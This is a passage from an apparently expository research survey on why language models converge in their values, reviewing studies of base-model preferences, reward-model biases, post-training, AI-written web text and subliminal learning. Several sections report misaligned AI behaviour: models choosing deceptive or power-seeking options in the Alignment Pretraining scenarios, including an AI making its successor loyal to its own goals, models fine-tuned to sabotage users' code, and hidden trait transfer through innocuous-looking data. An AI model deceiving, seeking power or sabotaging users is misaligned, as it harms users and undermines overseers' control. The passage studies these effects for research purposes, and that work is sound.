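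Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the same idea with metaphors. They had three base models complete the opening of a metaphor about time, and the completions were fairly varied. When they added "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might say, before the opening, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its completions. OLMo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85 per cent, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76 per cent. The base models could therefore narrow their answers without post-training, but not all to the same one. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow, but their most common metaphors for nostalgia were all different.

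Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects. The model learned the format and developed clear favourites for four of the five subjects they tested. In further runs they added one metaphor for each subject. The added comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers when it was already the model's favourite, and in 1 to 12 per cent when it was the sixth most popular. The model never learned odd comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, although five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor could teach it that one.

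They conclude that fine-tuning on examples reveals and amplifies convergence but does not introduce it. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a few repetitions were enough to teach the model an odd metaphor. The experiments also used only small models and five subjects. The word "serendipity" is probably an exception in a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never picked it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. Later training reduced this to 2 per cent. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, including some in which an invented tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". The link between these examples and the model's answers is only a correlation.

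The two studies are compatible if a base model has several strong candidates for each answer and supervised fine-tuning makes it consistently produce one of them. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) describes a similar effect in tasks that call for random outputs. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's outputs closely matched one pattern already present in the base model. The paper compares this pattern to the seed from which a crystal grows.

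How much a model's answers narrow at this stage depends on the training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of OLMo 3 7B. Fine-tuning on examples from two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the variety in meaning among the model's answers. After further fine-tuning on examples from more sources, the loss was 38 per cent, but preference training then removed another 23 percentage points. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent. These figures measure how much one model repeats itself, which it can do without agreeing with other models.

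None of this establishes where the base models' preferences came from. They could all favour "oak" because they were trained on the same pages, or because people everywhere who write about trees mention oaks.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

One-word answers are easy to compare, but people mostly ask models for longer texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

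Jiang and colleagues also report that answers to different requests usually have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar than that, because they share a subject and a format. They measured pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues took as the original study's threshold for convergence.

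In the original study, 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among answers with different ideas, so a real effect remains after the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors by what they compare time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent compared it to a river. Only 3.3 per cent used weaving metaphors, which the original study had described as a second, smaller group.

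The dispute is therefore mostly about how to measure agreement and how far it goes. Neither study compares the models' answers with people's, and people might also often choose the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### A background level for values

Before we interpret agreement about values, we need to know how much two models would agree on similar questions unrelated to values. This background level can be high even if the models learned from separate texts. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer option A to option B. Two people chosen at random will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If two models each sharpen this preference with k = 4, raising both shares to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, each will choose A about 84 per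 cent of the time and they will agree about 72 per cent of the time.

We can then apply the correction that Goel and colleagues used for shared errors, replacing chance agreement with this background level. Suppose two models agree on 85 per cent of moral choices and 75 per cent of arbitrary ones. Their agreement beyond the background is (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.4. If they had answered the arbitrary questions by picking at random between two options, the background would be 50 per cent and the result would be 0.7.

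Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, made a similar correction for a different task. They asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents, and compared the choices with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 overlapped on 62.3 per cent of their sentences, but 42.0 points of this came from favouring sentences of similar length in similar places. That left 20.3 points, compared with 4.0 for two human readers and a median of 9.3 for all pairs of models. The smallest models agreed with one another only about as much as the readers did. Part of the gap between models and readers came from the procedure, because the models ranked every sentence while the readers' choices were a random selection of their highlights. Treating both alike halved the gap for the two leading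 models.

A suitable baseline for agreement on values would come from choices that have the same format as the moral questions and divide people about as evenly. Agreement on one-word answers varies too much between categories to give a single baseline. When Parikh asked models to name a virtue, the most popular answer, "honesty", got only 23 per cent, one of the lowest shares for a top answer in the census. This low share doesn't show that the models disagree about right and wrong, because a model can name patience but value honesty more.

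Subtracting the level of agreement on questions with no best answer could also remove too much. If models sharpen whatever preferences they learn from people, the same process may affect both their favourite tree and their views on cruelty. Agreement about cruelty would still reflect something people value, even if it were no stronger than agreement about trees. The subtraction therefore tests whether models agree about values for a reason specific to values, and a result near zero would not show that their values are arbitrary.

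No comparison of models' values seems to have made this correction. Huang and colleagues found almost identical value profiles in ten models and checked that their results did not depend much on wording, randomness settings or language. These checks show that the profiles are stable, but arbitrary preferences, such as a model's preference for oak, can be stable too.

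## The same starting weights with different later training

Fine-tuning on example answers makes a base model's loose preferences about trees and metaphors consistent, and it may do the same to its values. Researchers can test this by giving one base model several kinds of post-training. They can also give several base models the same post-training and see what differences remain.

### What the comparison can show

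Suppose a researcher separately applies two post-training recipes to each of two base models, then scores the four resulting assistants from −10 to 10 on how strongly they prefer honesty to loyalty.

| | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Base model 2 | 6 | 3 |

Changing the recipe moves the score by 3 points, while changing the base model moves it by 1. We can write each score as

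v = m + b + p

where m is the average of all four scores, b is the effect of the base model and p is the effect of the recipe. Here m is 5, b is 0.5 or −0.5, and p is 1.5 or −1.5. Post-training has the larger effect, yet all four assistants prefer honesty. Their similarity lies in m, and the comparison explains only b and p. The shared preference could come from a pattern in all human writing, from web pages that both base models learned from, or from recipes that both reward honesty.

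Convergent value formation predicts that central values stay the same when later training changes. Shared bias predicts this too if the values came from overlapping texts, but not if they came from assistant training.

Even a strong effect of post-training would not show why developers aim at the same values, and they may have good reasons. Two companies might each reward honesty because people nearly everywhere dislike being lied to. The similarity would then come from assistant training and count as shared bias, even though most people value honesty. The models might give exactly the same answers if one company had instead copied the other's guidelines.

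### Llama and Hermes

Hung's study of how models prefer to be treated included two models with the same base weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3. Averaged over the five ways of asking, their scores for the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05. Llama's scores correlated at 0.60 with DeepSeek's, 0.58 with GLM's and 0.57 with GPT's, although Llama shares no weights with those models. This suggests that post-training determines such preferences, and that different companies' post-training can make them alike. Llama did not resemble every other company's model, though, as its correlation with Claude was 0.14.

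The main weakness is that Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1 per cent of the questions. More than half its replies were malformed, and about a third of them reached the length limit. Scores from so few answers are noisy, which would lower all of Hermes's correlations, and the highest was only 0.26. Hung says the result does not establish the effect of post-training and suggests repeating the comparison with a higher length limit.

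Hermes and Llama could have the same preferences and still correlate weakly, because Hermes's scores are noisy. If their preferences were identical, Hermes's correlations with other models would be a fixed fraction of Llama's. Hermes correlated at 0.26 with DeepSeek and 0.25 with GLM, while Llama correlated at 0.60 and 0.58, so the fraction was about 0.43 in both cases. By this rough calculation, Hermes and Llama should correlate with each other at about 0.43, or less if Llama's scores are noisy too. The observed correlation was 0.05, but with only 15 outcomes the standard error is more than 0.2, so chance could explain the difference. The fraction was smaller for GPT, and Hermes's correlation with Claude was negative, so Hermes and Llama may well have different preferences. These data can't show how different, or whether the same would hold for values that don't concern the models' own treatment.

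### Reward models with different starting weights

The reverse comparison gives clearer evidence that pretraining matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores to train assistants. They usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If those pairs fully determined the scores, the choice of starting model wouldn't affect them.

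Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The highest-scoring tokens were variants of "Love" for the reward model that started from Google's Gemma and variants of "Freedom" for the one that started from Llama.

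To measure this difference more widely, Christian and colleagues used a psychological word list with two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. They ranked the words by the scores they received from ten leading reward models, four of which started from Gemma and six from Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

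Agency words ranked higher as answers to "the best thing" in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups' ranks were normally distributed with the same spread, a random rank from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

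Both groups of models also had more communion words than agency words among their 10 top-scoring tokens, on average. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words. The split appeared in both the base models and the assistant versions, so it existed before either company's post-training.

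They then compared the assistant versions of the two families directly. For each word, they calculated

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in the Gemma model and q its probability in the Llama model. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.3 × −1.61, or −0.48. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap grew with model size in nearly every case.

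This seems to contradict the finding that models' values become more alike as they become more capable, but larger models may just put more probability on the word they already favour. If Gemma's probability for "Love" rose to 0.9 and Llama's stayed at 0.1, the score would be −1.10, more than twice as far from zero, although neither model's favourite had changed. The comparison also depends on a single question.

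### How much data closes the gap

The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in more than their starting weights, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". Training on the same preference data therefore made the two models more alike, as the shared-bias explanation would predict if companies trained on similar ratings.

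The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models closed after roughly 100,000 training pairs. A reward model that started from Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both after 106,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, so it may have preserved the bias as well.

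Christian and colleagues started their own training runs from models that had already been trained as assistants, so these runs don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The evidence that the difference began in pretraining comes from the two base models' word probabilities.

The mathematics of preference training helps to explain why a starting model's preferences can last. In the ideal case, an assistant gives answer y a probability proportional to

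P_start(y) × e^(β r(y))

where P_start(y) is the probability in the starting model, r(y) is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose the starting model favours "Freedom" over "Love" by 2 to 1. If the reward model scores the two words equally, the assistant keeps those odds. If the reward model has inherited the same preference and its scores differ by 0.7 after multiplying by β, the odds double to about 4 to 1. A developer who uses the same model as the starting point for both the assistant and the reward model therefore lets the preference in twice. But if the ratings favoured "Love" by 3 on the same scale, the odds would fall to about 1 to 10. A starting preference should thus survive when the ratings have little bearing on it, and disappear when they clearly oppose it.

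### Training three base models on chosen opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the base model and the post-training. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and used American survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups. They compared Democrats with Republicans, graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they made eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

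Every base model went through five post-training paths. One used only supervised fine-tuning. The others added preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order.

The researchers measured the result with an agreement score. If n₁ answers match the first group's most common answer and n₂ match the second's, the score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A model that reproduced the proportions of a 70 per cent Democratic training set would score 0.7, but most models exaggerated the imbalance. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning exaggerated it by 13 to 17 percentage points on average, for every base model and every pair of groups. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning exaggerated it by 0 to 8 points. The training path therefore made more difference than the base model. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores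 stayed close to the proportions in the training set.

The same Llama base model ended up with Democratic agreement scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the training set. Later training can evidently determine how a model answers contested political questions. The models had seen paraphrases of the questions used for these scores. On unseen questions, their answers shifted in the same direction, but by less.

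It is less clear that the models had learned opinions. Each answer option kept the same number throughout training. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options in the test, the effect of the training mixture on the agreement score also reversed in most cases. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which number to give. The study is therefore better evidence that training can control a model's survey answers than that it can give a model values that carry over to other situations.

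Before post-training, each of the three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set, so any two models agreed on at least 89.8 per cent of them. This agreement reflects a tendency to choose the first option, and Liu and colleagues rightly do not interpret it as a value. The experiment therefore can't show whether the base models had similar political views.

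The researchers also tested whether further training could remove a political leaning that post-training had created. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers removed it from every version of all three models. Preference training on balanced answers left most of it in place. When both supervised fine-tuning and preference training had taught the leaning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore neutrality with any mixture for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 Qwen versions and 8 of the 11 OLMo versions. A value that resists later training may therefore have come from an earlier stage of post-training rather than from pretraining.

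### Models from the same developer

Commercial developers rarely publish their base models, so outsiders often have to compare finished models from the same company. Ashkinaze and colleagues made this comparison using their test of whether models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from superficial features. Pairs of models from the same developer gave the same answer 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for pairs from different developers. A statistical model estimated the difference at 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 6.8).

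The effect is small beside the agreement between companies. The models followed the user's values about 30 per cent of the time, so two models choosing independently at that rate would agree on

0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58

or 58 per cent of the questions. Models from different companies were already about 14 points above this level, perhaps because they share training data or because some questions have a more obvious answer than others.

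The same-developer figure also depends heavily on OpenAI. Five of the nine models were from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Meta, so 10 of the 12 same-developer pairs were OpenAI pairs. Models from one company may share both pretraining data and post-training methods, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Which values form early and which form late

The studies differ in how directly the later training addressed what they measured, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the test questions, and the answers changed almost completely. Christian and colleagues used general preference data, in which presumably few examples involved a choice between love and freedom, and the starting model's preference lasted much longer. If the difference between Llama and Hermes is real, it may be because Meta and Nous Research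 trained their assistants differently on how to discuss themselves.

Broad differences of emphasis, such as agency versus communion, therefore appear to begin in pretraining, as do the moral categories that Yu and colleagues found in base models. Later training can easily set or change a model's answers to contested political questions, and the same may be true of its preferences about its own treatment. None of these four studies tests whether ordinary changes in post-training affect more central values, such as preferring kindness to cruelty. Betley and colleagues' work on narrow fine-tuning suggests that later training can undermine even those values, but they trained models to sabotage users' code, which no developer would ordinarily do.

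None of the four studies separates the effects of pretraining from those of ordinary assistant training. That would require training several base models with several complete assistant recipes and asking all the resulting models the same questions about values. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they used post-training to teach models selected survey answers rather than the general behaviour of an assistant.

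Even the full experiment would mainly explain differences between models. To find out why models are similar, researchers have to change something they have in common, such as the language or period of their training data, or whether that data includes text generated by AI assistants.

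## Assistant-written text in the training data

Recent models have probably all been trained on some text written by AI assistants, and this text may carry one assistant's values into a competitor's model.

### Four routes between developers

The least deliberate way for assistant-written text to enter training data is through the open web, and current corpora are recent enough to include pages published since AI assistants came into wide use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the latest dates that developers give for their training data, including June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for the pretraining of Grok 4.7. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot gave no date in the sources it examined. Claims about how much assistant-written text remains after developers filter their data, and whether it changes a model's values, rest mostly on inference.

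Published chat logs probably convey more of an assistant's judgment than ordinary web pages do, because they pair requests for advice with the assistant's replies. Vicuna, an early open assistant from 2023, is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Such logs may also end up in pretraining data by accident, but outsiders can check this only for models with open training data, such as Olmo 3.

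Developers can also have another company's model write training documents. For an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated nearly 15 million documents (about 11 billion tokens) using six models from five organisations, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This shows that the method is practical, but not how much commercial developers use it.

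The most direct route is distillation, a standard way for a company to train a small model from a large one, often using the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. A competitor usually sees only the text of the answers and has little reason to disclose that it trained on them, so outsiders look for indirect signs, such as a model misnaming itself. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT.

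If a model calls itself by another assistant's name, that is good evidence that it learned from text by or about that assistant, but it doesn't show how the text got into the training data. Thousands of web pages contain the sentence "I am ChatGPT", and a model could learn from them that assistants usually say this when asked who they are. The name is also a poor measure of how much else the model learned, because a developer can delete every mention of "ChatGPT" from a set of answers and keep all the moral judgments.

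### How much of the web assistants have written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

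Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the Pew Research Center, put the share at only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Pew reported the pages that its detector flagged, without a correction. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, the flagged share is

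q = s p + f (1 − p)

Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages, so its false positive rate is roughly 1 per cent. If 24 per cent of pages were AI pages and the detector flagged only 10 per cent of all pages, it would have to have missed about three in five AI pages. Missed pages may therefore account for some of the gap, but the two studies probably also differ in which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

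Both figures include old pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a usable publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied new websites in the Internet Archive and found that about 35 per cent were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that around half of new English-language articles are AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

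A pretraining corpus could contain much less AI text than a random sample of the web if its developer favours well-connected or official sources. AI text appears on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the most connected ones. Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov sites.

The share also doesn't measure what the text would teach a model. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. According to The Decoder, they found support for only two, that the range of meanings has narrowed and that the tone has become more positive. A cheerful page about a hair salon could make a model more cheerful, but it would teach the model little about moral questions such as whether to report a brother who steals.

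### Training models on text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text in a pretraining corpus can change how a model behaves as an assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens from longer, higher-quality documents. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they used a list of terms to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced the removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data by repeating other documents. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AIs choose the misaligned action, such as deceiving people or seeking power,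 in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The generated documents covered situations like those in the article-based scenarios, and the researchers held back the textbook-based ones to see whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option when told that it was an AI assistant.

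| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The small effect of adding documents about misaligned AIs did not carry over.

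All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned option on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs now chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary data, reversing the earlier difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

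The lasting difference might have been smaller or larger if post-training had focused more on the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly concerned users' harmful requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, on a small scale, and tested the models with two-option questions rather than real tasks.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found related effects in larger models. They fine-tuned base models on documents describing an AI with an unusual trait, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare, and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. This raised the average score for showing the trait, across four traits, from 24.5 to 53.6 out of 100 in Qwen3-14B and from 27.2 to 42.5 in Llama 3.3 70B. They also cite work in which developers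 use such documents to teach a model the values in a written constitution. If several companies do this with similar constitutions, their base models could become more alike before post-training begins.

### Why this does not explain existing similarity

*Alignment Pretraining* shows that text about AI can change the values a model expresses as an assistant. Tice and colleagues did not compare models from separate developers or measure how often their own models agreed, so the paper doesn't show that such text gave existing models similar values.

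A rough calculation shows that the effect on agreement could go either way. If two models each choose the misaligned option with probability r, independently on every question, they agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

With the ordinary data, r is 0.45 and two models agree 51 per cent of the time. If both had trained on the documents about aligned AIs, r would be 0.09 and they would agree 84 per cent of the time. If both had trained on data without text about AI, r would be 0.31 and they would agree 57 per cent of the time. On this calculation, the text about AI already on the web makes models slightly less alike. Real models don't choose independently, and the same text might push them towards the same option on the same questions, so the true effect could be different.

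The filter also selected text by subject, regardless of who wrote it. It would remove a novelist's story about a murderous computer but keep an assistant's marriage advice that didn't mention AI. The experiment therefore mostly concerns text about AI, while the worry about assistant-generated text covers everything assistants write.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat". The effect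 appeared in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and Qwen2.5 7B.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Imagine a model with two weights, a and b, both initially 0. The numbers it produces depend on a + b, and its preference for cats depends on a. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A student that starts at 0 and learns to match the teacher's numbers raises both weights to 0.5, because they contribute equally to the sum. Its preference for cats is now 0.5, although it was trained only on numbers. In a student with a different arrangement of weights, matching the numbers need not change its preference for cats.

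The same argument works for large models if the changes are small. Let δ be the change that gave the teacher its preference, and let J describe how the outputs on the unrelated data respond to small changes in the weights. With squared error as the measure of mismatch, a student with the same starting weights takes a first training step of ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

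δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data is about. With different starting weights, J differs between teacher and student, and nothing guarantees any overlap.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation based on directions in a model's activations, like those Yu and colleagues used for moral foundations. It found that adding a model's own direction for a trait helped predict the text the model produced when it had that trait, while adding another model's direction helped less reliably.

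### How far hidden transfer can reach

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares student models from two developers. Qwen2.5 7B was told to love cats and then wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on them named cats in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

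Weak transfer between different models is therefore possible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied it in small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many of the biased teacher's students preferred the animal more than every control did, and the typical increase among them.

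| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

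The effect in the last row is small, but chance still does not explain it. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to damage the student's general ability.

Tang and colleagues found wider transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This transfer is less hidden than it sounds, because a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the text doesn't mention bears, and the student learns from that probability. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one once the researchers had removed animal names.

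Preferences pass between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two 2026 studies that found this, and Tang and colleagues note that preferences passed between families even after researchers had filtered the text. Prose can contain many hints of a preference that a filter misses, such as which examples are chosen or what is praised, and any capable model can learn from them.

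Hidden signals are thus a plausible source of similarity among models that share starting weights, such as the many assistants that different groups have built from Llama. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up related preferences along with the teacher's, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student can get better at counting letters by training on a better counter's answers to unrelated requests. Hidden signals are probably too weak to matter much between companies that pretrain their own models, but those models can still learn one another's values from the meaning of the text. An answer explaining why Heinz should steal the drug teaches that judgment to any model that trains on it, whatever its starting weights.

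### Comparing corpora from before and after assistants

The most direct test of whether assistant-generated text makes models alike would be to pretrain several models on text from before assistants became common and several on later text. All the models would have the same design, amount of data and post-training, but each would be trained on a separate sample of text from its period, since the question is how closely separately trained models agree. If assistant-generated text makes models alike, the models trained on later text should agree with each other more than those trained on earlier text do.

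The filtered and unfiltered models in *Alignment Pretraining* come fairly close to this design because they differ only in part of their data. The main differences from the design are that the filter removed text by subject instead of author, and that each condition had only one model.

A comparison by date has its own problem, which is that much else changed after 2022. Later text discusses different events and, above all, has far more to say about AI. A third group of models could train on later text from which a detector had removed the AI-written pages. But some would remain. If 24 per cent of pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the others, the AI-written share of what is left is

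(0.24 × 0.20) / (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

or 6 per cent. The post-training examples matter too. If an existing assistant wrote them, they would teach its judgments to every group and could hide the difference that the experiment is looking for.

### How little text a model may need

On a rival account, the amount of assistant-written text hardly matters. Once a model has learned what an AI assistant is, it can infer how one would answer, much as an actor can play a butler after reading a few novels. Models from different companies would play similar assistants because they had learned the same concept of the role, even if their training data contained very few of one another's answers.

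Tice and colleagues' results give this some support. They added documents about aligned AIs to one model's training data only at the very end of base-model training, so the documents made up less than a thousandth of all its training text. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had received about ten times as many such documents throughout. However, the documents closely matched the test. The researchers had generated about 2,800 for each article question, and assistant-generated text on the web is far less concentrated.

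The words "Sure! Happy to help." were enough to make the base models produce stock metaphors, as trained assistants do, which also fits the rival account. But Fortier and colleagues found that showing a base model three familiar metaphors, with no mention of an assistant, narrowed its answers as well, so some of the narrowing may come from any cue to answer conventionally. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others. The researchers suggest that it may have seen more assistant-like text in pretraining, which would mean that the amount of such text matters after all.

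Varying the share of assistant-written text in the training data could distinguish the two accounts. If models learn values from the answers themselves, agreement between models should keep rising as the share goes from 1 to 5 to 25 per cent. If they only need to learn what an assistant is, most of the rise should come with the first small amount. In that case, the 6 per cent that a detector misses would be enough to spoil the comparison.

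## Chinese and Western models compared

Chinese and American models have far more in common than their nationalities suggest, so they are a weaker natural experiment than they appear. Different companies do build them, for publics that speak different languages and under governments that want different things from them. If the two groups were otherwise independent, shared values would suggest that human data had led each group to those values separately.

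### What a clean comparison would need

For their similar values to be evidence of convergent formation, Chinese and Western models would need separate training corpora, with few pages or translations in common. But both probably rely heavily on English web pages. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, cite an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English. They also note that neither Meta nor DeepSeek reveals its training data, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

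Independent formation would also require that neither group learned from the other's outputs. DeepSeek-V3's tendency to introduce itself as ChatGPT suggests, but does not prove, that it learned from ChatGPT's. Each group would then have to develop its own idea of a good assistant. But training models to be helpful, honest and harmless is now standard, and Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies may have inherited American values along with American training methods.

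All these failures make Chinese and American models more alike, so similarity between them is weak evidence of convergent formation. A clear difference is fairly good evidence that a value depends on who trained the model. Without answers from people in both countries, we also can't tell whether the models agree on something that Chinese and American people agree on too.

### What Chinese rules require

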